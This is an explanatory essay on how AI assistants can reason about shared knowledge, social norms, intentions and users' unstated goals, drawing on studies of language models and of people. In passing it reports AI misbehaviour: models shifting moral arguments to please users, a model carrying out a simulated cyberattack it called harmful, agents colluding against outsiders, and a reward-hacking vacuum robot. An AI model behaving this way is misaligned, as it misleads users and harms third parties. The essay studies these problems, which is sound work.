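The Reciprocator's programmers gave it the rule that a belief about what both players know can rest only on what both have seen. Language models have to apply a similar rule without having it built in. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST).

Two copies of the same model each receive a profession, for example tailor and surgeon. Both see the same four words in random order, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. In this example, "fabric" belongs to the tailor, "scalpel" belongs to the surgeon, "stitches" relates loosely to both, and "bicycle" relates to neither. Each player's prompt includes what the other knows, so they only have to find the focal point. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten pairs of professions,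 with three versions of the knowledge condition and three kinds of instructions: answer directly, reason step by step, or think specifically about what the other player knew. This made 1,260 games.

A player can find the expected word by using only what is common knowledge.

| | Common knowledge about the players | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each knows the other's profession** | a tailor and a surgeon | stitches | nearly 100% | under half |
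| **Only the tailor knows the other's profession** | one is a surgeon | scalpel | nearly 100% | about 20–30% |
| **Neither knows** | nothing | bicycle | struggles unless told to think about the other player | 10–30% if told to think about the other player, otherwise almost none |

When only the tailor knew who the other player was, the usual mistake was that the tailor picked a word like "fabric" or "stitches", even though the surgeon could not know that these words meant anything special to their partner. One model wrote that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, although its prompt stated the opposite. Rocca and colleagues identify this confusion of private with mutual knowledge as the main cause of failure.

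When neither player knew the other's profession, the most common failure was projection. A model playing a carpenter chose "sawdust" because the word suited its own profession and the other player "might use the same logic". The other player was a pianist, who by the same logic would have chosen "crescendo". Models that projected often also forgot that their profession was secret, since a player who forgets this will think its own word is obvious. In other games, the models correctly described who knew what but still chose different words.

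Asking models to reason more did not reliably help. It made lucky matches on unexpected words less common, but only the most capable models then found the expected word more often. The weaker models in EAST could not use what they were told about their partner's knowledge, whereas GPT-5.4 played Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game almost perfectly once it was told what its opponent believed.

The results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model in the test, and 12 of the other 13 were open models with 1 billion to 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists and judged every model's reasoning, so it may have had an advantage in recognising which word was meant to connect two professions.

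The scoring is debatable as well. When neither player knows anything about the other, any rule that ignores professions works if both players follow it. Two copies of a model that chose the alphabetically first word would always match, but with the carpenter and the pianist they would match on "crescendo", which Rocca and colleagues would count as accidental. This objection doesn't account for the models that failed, since in nearly all of their mismatches at least one player picked the word for its own profession.

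Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested pairs of people, who might also find the game hard. Almost a quarter of De Freitas and colleagues' participants treated a secret as common knowledge, even though they were judging other people's secrets, which should be easier than setting aside a fact about oneself.

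## Norms as limits on what people want done

Couples and groups share rules, and a rule can stop people from doing what they want. Suppose Ana, Ben and two friends are sharing a plate of dumplings and one is left. Ben leaves it, perhaps out of politeness. An assistant that explains everything he does by what he wants will conclude that he probably doesn't want it, and may order too few dumplings next time.

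### The last dumpling

Before Ben does anything, the assistant puts the chance that he wants the dumpling at 0.7. Someone who doesn't want it always leaves it. If there is no norm against taking the last piece, someone who does want it leaves it 10% of the time, perhaps because the conversation distracts them. If there is such a norm, they leave it 90% of the time out of politeness. The assistant can apply Bayes' rule, as it did to Ben's walk, but the answer depends on whether it thinks the norm exists.

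| What the assistant assumes | Chance that Ben leaves it if he wants it | Chance that he wants it, given that he left it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no norm | 0.1 | 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.30) = 19% |
| Even odds that there is a norm | 0.5 | 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30) = 54% |
| There is certainly a norm | 0.9 | 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.30) = 68% |

When Ben leaves the dumpling, an assistant that ignores norms is badly misled, and its estimate of the chance that he wants it falls from 70% to 19%. An assistant that is sure of the norm hardly changes its estimate, because a polite Ben would usually leave the dumpling whether he wanted it or not. It can also tell that it needs better evidence of what he wants, such as what he orders when he eats alone.

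Ben's leaving the dumpling is also evidence that the norm exists. A diner leaves it 93% of the time with the norm and 37% without it, so his choice raises the probability of the norm from 50% to 72%. If Ana and the two friends had already passed it up, the assistant would have been 94% sure of the norm before Ben's turn. After he left it too, the assistant would have put the chance that he wants it at 67%. This assumes that the diners' appetites are unrelated. If the dumplings have gone cold, nobody will want the last one, and the assistant will wrongly infer a norm.

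### Learning rules by watching

Designers can't just give a machine a list of all such rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) points out that many of them are largely invisible even to the people who follow them, so machines will often have to learn them.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that learn rules much as the assistant did at the dinner table. The agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent pursues its own reward but assumes that the others may all be following the same rules. When the others repeatedly pass up an action that would earn them reward, the agent suspects that a rule forbids it.

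Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain effect, such as stepping onto someone else's land where there are apples. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each of 68 possible rules separately.

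To judge how well a rule explains what the others did, the learner works out what they would do if they pursued their own rewards under that rule. This is inverse planning with a rule as the unknown. The learner also assumes that everyone else already knows the rules with certainty. This may be false, but it means the learner doesn't have to model what the others believe about the rules, which avoids nested beliefs.

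In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. The rules also helped the group gather more apples and lose fewer fields than a group without them.

However, the learner accepted far too many rules. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real ones, but only 32% of those it accepted were real. Some of the false rules came from coincidences. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, the learner never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred that moving was forbidden at such times. Other false rules overlapped with real ones, and the learner accepted them too because it evaluated each rule separately.

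The learner also missed a real rule. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, which was hard because it meant running after the cleaner. After 300 steps, the learner's confidence in this obligation averaged only 0.4, because the learner often mistook a rule that was hard to follow for no rule at all. An assistant with both weaknesses might decide that Ben mustn't eat snails because he never orders them and, because he often forgets to call his mother on Sundays, fail to notice that he is supposed to.

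Obligations were also harder to pass on than prohibitions. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with newcomers, a prohibition on overpicking survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a newcomer could learn the duties of its role from only one other agent.

### What punishment adds

Those agents never punished each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that in real groups, sanctions give people evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it.

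Suppose one of the friends takes the last dumpling. A diner does this 63% of the time without the norm and 7% with it, so the odds that the norm exists fall by a factor of nine. Ana then glares at him. If people glare at someone who takes the last piece 60% of the time when there is a norm and 3% when there isn't, the glare multiplies the odds by 20. Together, his taking the dumpling and her glare raise the odds by a factor of 2.2, almost as much as if he had left the dumpling (2.5).

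*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) studies how punishment leads agents to comply. Eight agents start with no notion of a rule and learn by trial and error as they look for berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent starts getting only 1 point for each berry it eats. The delay makes it very hard for agents to learn which berry harmed them.

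The agents can also zap each other with a beam, which costs the user 20 points and the target 35. One version of the game has no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. Eating it changes the agent's colour, which only the other agents can see, and an agent that zaps the offender gains 15 points instead of losing 20. A third version adds an identical taboo on a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule".

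The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first stopped zapping innocent agents, then became good at catching offenders, and finally learned not to eat the taboo berry. The silly rule, which made a second berry taboo, sped this up because it produced more offenders to practise on. Later in training, agents with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

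The overall benefit was modest. The silly rule increased the group's total reward only midway through training, and the difference remained significant in only two of ten periods after correction for multiple tests. The researchers chose the taboos and built in the reward for punishing offenders, so the experiment doesn't explain where rules come from.

It does show that agents can come to follow a useful rule without any model of each other's wants or beliefs. But such agents can't tell whether a rule is worth keeping, and they punish eating the harmless berry as well as the poisonous one. People can have this problem too. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) notes that the sanctions that sustain cooperation sometimes also enforce harmful practices.

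### Knowing a rule and caring about it

An agent can know a rule perfectly well and still not be moved by it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan represent the two separately. When an action would break a possible rule, its value to the agent is

reward − P(rule) × cost of breaking it

The probability represents how sure the agent is that the rule exists, and the penalty how much it cares about following it. Suppose the dumpling is worth 2 to Ben and the penalty for breaking the rule is 3. If he is 50% sure of the rule, taking the dumpling is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so he takes it. If he is 90% sure, it is worth 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7, so he leaves it. If the penalty is zero, he takes it no matter how sure he is.

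Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents a high penalty for breaking norms. They think motivation is less of a problem for machines than for people, because designers can often build machines that want to comply. That may be too optimistic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a language model frequently carried out a cyberattack in simulations, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

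Why people follow a norm matters too. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes between people who follow a norm as an end in itself and people who follow it for some other reason, such as fear of punishment. Most people probably do both. The difference shows when nobody is watching. If Ben holds back only because he fears Ana's glare, he will take the dumpling once she leaves the room.

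Research published by the Knight First Amendment Institute defines *normative competence* as the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. A machine with only this ability might learn to reduce sanctions by hiding its offences. According to the same research, AI systems therefore need incentives to comply with norms and help enforce them.

### "What if everybody did that?"

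An agent that can only learn existing rules has no guidance in new situations. Suppose Ana and Ben can't decide where to eat, so their assistant books a table at both restaurants and plans to cancel one an hour before dinner. No rule forbids this, and either restaurant can cope with one late cancellation. But if every assistant did the same, restaurants would have empty tables every night while turning other diners away.

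This way of judging an action is called *universalization*. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether ordinary people use it. They focused on *threshold problems*, in which an action is harmless if a few people do it and harmful to everyone if many do.

In their main story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook lets anyone catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others have no interest in it, while in the other they would all like to use it but hold back out of concern for the fish. The actual consequences of John's choice are the same in both versions, but 76% of participants found it acceptable when the others weren't interested, compared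 with 44% when they were.

Levine and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. Let *n* be the number of people who would do the thing if they felt free to, and U(*n*) how well things would go if they all did. Then

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(*n*)) + β))

Here τ is how strongly people weigh the consequences, and β is how readily they approve of actions in general. If letting everyone do the action would make no difference, β alone determines the answer, and a β of −1.15 gives the 76%. If losing the fish adds about 1.4 to the exponent, the result is the 44%.

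The formula counts the people who would act if they *felt free* to, because asking what would happen if everyone did it gives absurd results. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, but few people want to become one even though everybody is free to.

Participants might have taken the others' restraint as evidence of a norm against the hook. To test this, Levine and colleagues wrote a version in which all the others refused the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. John's using it was acceptable to 51% of participants when widespread use would have wiped out the fish and to 93% when it would have done no harm, even though the others behaved the same way in both cases. In another version, John ran a tour boat and would not have suffered if the fish died, but participants still objected when many fishermen were interested in the hook, so they were considering everyone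 who used the lake.

Not everyone reasons this way. When participants judged the story with several different numbers of interested people, 55% always found John's action acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell most sharply where the fish would start to die out. The main comparisons excluded about four in ten participants for failing control questions. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar pattern to adults in a simpler story about taking stones from a path, but most gave the same answer whether or not other children wanted stones.

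If one copy of an assistant with millions of users decides that double-booking is fine, the other copies will probably decide the same. The assistant's designers therefore have more reason than John to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to double-book.

### Whether models judge consistently

An assistant that must make such judgments should reach the same verdict when the relevant facts are the same. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A simulated user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave a reason for an action and a reason against it, and asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated every answer, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

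| What changed | Effect on the final verdict |
|---|---|
| The user also talked about the weather | No effect |
| The two reasons came in the opposite order | Reversed in 13–22% of cases |
| The reasons came in separate messages instead of one | Reversed in 10–24% of cases |
| The user said which action they favoured | Moved toward the user's view by up to 6.5% of the scale on average |

The order effect is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. It was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages, where models gave more weight to the later one. A user who ends with "but it would hurt my sister" may mean that this worries them most, and a human adviser might also give it more weight. The researchers also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small shift in weight could reverse a verdict.

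The user's opinion has a smaller effect, but one that is harder to excuse. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted toward the user's view, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. Models also changed their arguments to support what the user wanted, which Tennant and colleagues call *moral deliberative sycophancy*. A user who says they think double-booking is all right, and asks whether it is, may get a well-argued case for it and never learn that the model would have given someone else a case against it.

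But a consistent model can still be wrong or stubborn. In dilemmas about AI agents, Claude barely changed its position when the user gave it new reasons in favour of an action. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, argue that models should sometimes be inconsistent, provided they have recognizable reasons and make them transparent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model by rewarding good moral arguments. Its verdicts no longer depended on the order of the options, but it was still sycophantic and sensitive to framing. Testing for order effects helps detect bad reasoning, but passing the test is little evidence of good reasoning.

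### Whose standards the assistant should follow

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to book the Thai restaurant although it's Ben's turn to choose. If its job is to satisfy the preferences of whoever is using it, it should book the Thai place. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this view *preferentist* and argue against it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think an AI system should follow standards that fit its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone the role affects should help set those standards. A good assistant for a couple would presumably remind Ana that it's Ben's turn.

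One of their arguments is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with the context. Ben wants the last dumpling when he eats alone but declines it in company, so the assistant can't work out what to do for him from either choice alone. One reply is that politeness is just another thing Ben cares about. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's equation treats it this way, as a penalty subtracted from his reward. A model of preferences can therefore include norms, but the assistant still has to decide whose preferences count when Ana cares less about taking turns than Ben does.

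The usual preferentist answer for several people is to add up their preferences. With the values from the dinner without phones, the two restaurants tie, since each gives one diner 3 and the other 2. If Ana then says that Thai food is worth 6 to her, the sum favours Thai every week unless Ben exaggerates too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that aggregation can reward this kind of misreporting. Taking turns avoids the problem because nobody has to compare how much Ana and Ben want things.

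Adding up Ana's and Ben's preferences also leaves out the restaurants and other diners. Korinek and Balwit, in Brookings' *Aligned with whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment*, whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, which also considers its effects on everyone else. The double-booking assistant has good direct alignment but poor social alignment. Better inference about Ana and Ben won't fix this, because the assistant already knows what they want. Korinek and Balwit propose enforcing existing norms on the people who develop and operate AI systems, and designing new norms for the systems themselves.

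The problem grows when AI agents deal with each other. The Centre for Human Progress warns that agents could each serve their user faithfully and still collude like a cartel, harming people outside the deal. If the booking agents of the Thai and Italian restaurants agreed to raise prices, each would be doing what its owner wanted, but Ana and Ben would pay more.

Standards can also go wrong if they leave out the user. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that philosophers discover the one true moral theory and engineers build it into every robot. The Jones family sends its robot out for groceries, but it never comes back because the theory requires it to help the world's poorest people instead. Baum uses the story to show that AI systems face several kinds of demands, including those of morality, the law and the user's intentions. The story is a stronger objection to following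 morality alone than to following role standards, since any sensible standard for a shopping robot would require it to return with the groceries.

Getting everyone affected to agree on role standards is the harder problem. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* treats universalization and imagined bargaining as ways for one person to work out what everyone could agree to. An assistant could use these methods when asking the restaurants and other diners is impractical, but it would be guessing what they would agree to, and might guess in its user's favour.

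The companies that build AI systems write many of the standards themselves, and their standards differ. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a moral rule, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Both are general-purpose assistants, so if that role has an agreed standard, at least one of them isn't following it.

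Even so, standards seem better for deciding what an assistant may do, and preferences for choosing among the options that remain. For Friday's dinner, a standard about other diners rules out booking two tables, and the couple's own rule lets Ben choose. The assistant doesn't need to know that he wants Italian until it has applied both.

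## When the outcome is not what was intended

When the assistant took Ben at his word and booked the Thai restaurant, Ana got two turns in a row, which nobody had intended. After a mishap like this, people try to work out what the other person intended, then decide how much to hold the result against that person. An assistant has to work out what the person intends with every request, because few requests describe everything the person wants to achieve.

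### Completing a failed attempt

By the age of 18 months, children can infer what someone meant to do from a failed attempt. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed them an adult who tried and failed to do something simple with a toy. In one case the adult tried three times to hang a loop on a prong and missed each time. The children never saw these acts succeed, yet they did what the adult had been trying to do.

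A child who copied only the movements would have dropped the loop too. But a child might also put the loop on the prong because it looks like a good place for it, without thinking about the adult. Meltzoff therefore included control groups and, in a second experiment, replaced the adult with an inanimate object. According to Macmillan's *Imitating intentions*, 18-month-olds who see a person fail to pull the ends off a dumbbell will pull them off, but they don't imitate a mechanical device at all. They seem to look for an intention only when a person makes the attempt. At the same age, most of Repacholi and Gopnik's toddlers handed over the food that the experimenter liked.

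### Wrongness and blame

Adults care about intentions too, but how much depends on what they are judging. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar and lose control of their cars on the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal, who hits a tree, can expect a $250 fine, while Peter, who hits a girl, faces at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet few people would want them to get the same sentence.

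Cushman separated the influences on such judgments by writing stories that independently varied what a person wanted, what they believed and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether she burns it. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another group of 160 rated how much blame the person deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in their ratings that each factor explained.

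| | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she believed she would cause harm | 62% | 50% |
| Whether she wanted to cause harm | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm occurred | 3% | 22% |

The outcome hardly affected how wrong people thought the act was, but it substantially affected how much they blamed the person who did it. In a further experiment, judgments of punishment also depended on both the person's state of mind and the harm caused.

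Beliefs mattered more than wants in both columns. Cushman finds this intuitive, because it is wrong to serve a guest a cake while believing it is poisoned, even without wanting to hurt them, but not wrong to serve it while hoping it is poisoned, with no reason to think it is.

Cushman suggests that people judge in two ways at once. In one, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the action and examine the state of mind behind it. This would explain why people who try to cause harm and fail get less blame if the harm then happens for an unrelated reason than if it never happens. If Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then burns her hand on a kettle, people blame Jenny less than if her partner's hand had stayed unhurt, presumably because they trace the burn to the kettle and look no further.

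In practice, the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate. Kupfer et al. (2026) note in *Mental States* that people also infer mental states from outcomes, so a bad result can make them think worse of the intention. Cushman's participants didn't have to guess, because the stories stated what Jenny wanted and believed. Ben's only evidence is the booking, and if the dinner is bad enough, he may start to suspect that Ana pushed for it.

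### When a partner slips

Like the Bayesian Reciprocator, people who interact repeatedly have to deal with each other's unintended actions. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* describes an experiment in which Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for up to 139 rounds against the same partner. Random errors sometimes changed a player's intended move, and students saw the move their partner actually made.

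A player in this position has reason to be lenient. Suppose partners intend to cooperate 90% of the time, and 10% of all moves come out as the opposite of what was intended. Accidental defections then make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of moves and deliberate ones 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so half of the defections a player sees are accidents.

Tit-for-tat does not allow for this. If Ben slips, Ana copies his defection in the next round while he copies her earlier cooperation, and they take turns defecting until someone slips again. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time, however rare the slips are. If each could see what the other had meant to do and copied that instead, a slip would affect only its own round, and they would cooperate 90% of the time.

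But people who can see an intention don't necessarily base their response on it. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, one player chose among three dice, and the roll decided which of three amounts of money the other player got. The choice of die showed what the first player intended, though luck could produce a different result. The second player could then add to the first player's earnings or subtract from them. Of 30 people in this role, 14 based their response on both the intention and the outcome, 11 on the outcome alone, and none on the intention alone, while five responded the same way regardless of either.

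An assistant that books the wrong table by accident is therefore likely to lose some of its users' goodwill, even if they can see it was trying to help.

### A test for which outcomes someone intended

Most actions have several foreseeable results, and people usually intend only some of them. Suppose Ana books the Thai restaurant herself, although it's Ben's turn. She knows that she will eat Thai food and that Ben will lose his turn, but she may have intended both results or only one.

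*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a test for intention. Roughly, a person intends a result if they would have acted differently if their action had made no difference to it. To apply the test to Ana, we imagine that she will get the result whatever she books, and check whether she still has a reason to book the Thai place.

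Suppose she values Thai food at 3 and Italian food at 2. She values Ben losing a turn at −0.5 if she is fond of him today and at 0.5 if she is angry with him.

| | Worth to a fond Ana | Worth to an angry Ana |
|---|---|---|
| **She books Thai** | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| **She books Italian** | 2 | 2 |
| **She books Italian** but somehow gets Thai food | 3 | 3 |
| **She books Italian** but Ben loses his turn anyway | 1.5 | 2.5 |
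| **She books Italian** but both happen anyway | 2.5 | 3.5 |

If Ana, who is fond of Ben, were sure to get Thai food either way, she would book the Italian place (3 against 2.5). If Ben were going to lose his turn either way, she would still book the Thai place. So she intended to eat Thai food, and Ben's lost turn was a side effect.

An angry Ana shows why the rough version of the test isn't enough. If she were sure of her Thai food, she would still book the Thai restaurant to spite Ben (3.5 against 3), and if Ben were sure to lose his turn, she would still book it for the food (3.5 against 2.5). Taken one at a time, neither result passes the test, although she wants both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of results that would remove her reason to act. If *a* is what she did and O is a set of results, they look for the smallest O for which

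value of *a* ≤ value of the best alternative, with O fixed as *a* would have left it

Ana intended to affect every result in that set. If she is angry, the set contains both the food and the lost turn. When she isn't sure what will happen, the values are averages over the outcomes she thinks are possible.

A second step deals with actions that turn out badly. A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to treat a cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count as intended only the best of the results the agent thought possible. They add that if success is unlikely, it's more natural to say that the surgeon hoped to save the patient than that the surgeon intended to.

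The test's result also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both effects. But if the alternative is the job everyone expected him to take, which pays the same and would have pleased his parents, the money is no longer a reason for his choice, and he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right comparison, and so about what someone intended.

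They measure blame separately, since people can deserve it for things they did not intend. If an alternative would have made a bad outcome less likely, then

blame = (probability given the action − probability given the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes inconvenience count for less as an excuse. Suppose booking without checking leads to a dinner nobody intended 30% of the time, checking first reduces this to 5%, checking costs 0.2, and N is 1. The assistant's degree of blame for the Thai dinner is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The probabilities can differ from the ones the agent had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug by what the warnings said. By the same standard, an assistant that could have looked up whose turn it was isn't excused because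 it didn't.

All of this assumes we already know what Ana wants and believes. Someone who sees only her booking would have to infer both first, and can't tell from her actions alone whether they reflect what she wanted or a mistake.

### Requests that leave things out

Most requests to an assistant state an action and leave out the purpose. Street gives the example of "Help me file my tax return", which could come from someone who wants an accountant, wants the form completed, or wants to learn how taxes work. A wrong guess can be serious if the assistant can act by itself. A user who complains about their boss might want help asking for clearer instructions, but an assistant could send a letter of resignation instead.

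Stating the goal more exactly doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the exact statement can also be wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for every bit of dirt it cleans up. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

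Another approach is to let the machine infer what people want by watching what they do, as the assistant did with Ben's walk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with this. If a robot watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's wants, it will want coffee for itself, rather than want the person to have it. This is easy to fix. The harder problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare beans are, and the robot should ask about things it doesn't understand, such as what the steam button does.

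### The assistance game

To allow for teaching and asking, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the situation as a game between a person and a machine, now usually known as an *assistance game*. At the start, the person learns θ, a description of what they want. The machine does not see θ and has only a prior over what it might be. In each round, both see the state of the world *s*, the person takes an action *h*, the machine takes an action *m*, and both receive the same reward

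*r*(*s*, *h*, *m*; θ)

Both try to maximize the sum of these rewards on average, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The machine can't earn much without knowing what the person wants, and the person earns more when the machine knows, so both have a reason to share information even though no rule requires the machine to learn about θ or the person to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a machine make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

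Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly better. Someone who ignored the machine would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The machine would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth only 1.00, but the machine then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The same trade is worthwhile for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

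An assistant that takes every action at face value would misread this person, who made a paperclip to communicate what they wanted. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to choose actions that teach the assistant, even if those actions aren't the best way to do the task.

The game is also easier to solve than the interactive POMDPs described earlier, in which an agent needs models of its partner's models. In an assistance game, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the game to an ordinary POMDP in which each hidden state combines a state of the world with a possible θ. The machine can then play optimally by keeping track of the current state and its belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018)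 uses the structure of the game to compute exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster. In its example, a person and a robot prepare a meal and only the person knows the recipe.

This avoids nested modelling only because the calculation assumes that the person and machine have agreed beforehand how each will act for every possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a human user this way. Two players who must find such an agreement separately face a much harder problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that computing the best agreement is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. It proposes learning methods for a subclass of assistance games based on communication. In these methods, one player's behaviour changes more slowly than the other's, so the other has something steady to adapt to.

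The basic game also has only one person. If the assistant works for both Ana and Ben, there are two values of θ, and they conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this case for later work.

### When to ask

The assistance game gives a simple rule for deciding whether the assistant should ask what the user means or guess. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −L, and the assistant's best guess is right with probability *p*. Asking takes some of the user's time and patience, which we count as a loss of *c*, and we assume for now that the answer always reveals what the user wants.

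Acting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)L on average, and asking is worth 1 − *c*. Asking is better when

(1 − *p*)(1 + L) > *c*

The left side is the chance of being wrong times the difference in payoff between being right and wrong. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Ben wants Italian food, and asking him a question lowers the payoff by 0.2.

| | Acting is worth | Asking is worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
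| **L = 4**: he must pay in advance, with no refund | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.8 | Ask |
| **L = 0.5**: he can cancel the table | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.8 | Act |

The assistant is equally sure in both cases, so a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would lead to the wrong choice in one of them. With these numbers, it should be more than 96% sure before paying for a dinner that Ben can't get refunded, but about 87% is enough for a table he can cancel. After seeing Ben walk to the Italian restaurant, the assistant was 94% sure of his taste, so it could book the table but should ask before paying for the dinner.

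Some answers, such as "anything is fine", are uninformative. If a question gets a useful answer with probability *q* and the assistant otherwise learns nothing, asking is better when *q*(1 − *p*)(1 + L) > *c*. For the prepaid dinner, *q* must be above 0.4. If Ben says "anything is fine" more than 60% of the time, the assistant should instead ask him a question he will answer, such as which of two menus he likes better.

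The calculation also depends on the assistant knowing how reliable its guesses are, and the models in Li and colleagues' negotiations mostly did not know this. Suppose the assistant believes it is right 90% of the time but is actually right 60% of the time. It will book the table without asking, which is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, half of what it would have gained by asking.

### Mistaking an action for a lesson

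If people sometimes act in order to teach, a machine can learn more from them by assuming that they do, but this assumption can also lead it to learn things that aren't true. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the effects of wrongly assuming that a person is teaching with those of failing to notice that they are.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A person shows it a route that stays on the pavement. Milli and Dragan call the person *literal* if they take any good route, and *pedagogic* if they choose the route that teaches the robot most. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show the robot that it is allowed.

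Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is literal, seeing them on the pavement lowers that probability from 1/2 to 1/3. If it assumes they are pedagogic, the probability drops to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only going for a walk, the robot has ruled out the grass without good reason.

Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming a teacher is never the better of the two mistakes, in any game where person and machine share the same payoff. The proof compares the four possible pairs:

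1. A pedagogic person does best with a robot that expects teaching, because that robot is designed for them.
2. A pedagogic person with a literal-minded robot does no better than that. But they do at least as well as a literal person with the same robot, since they teach in order to improve on the literal person's results.
3. A literal person does at least as well with a literal-minded robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal-minded robot is designed for them.

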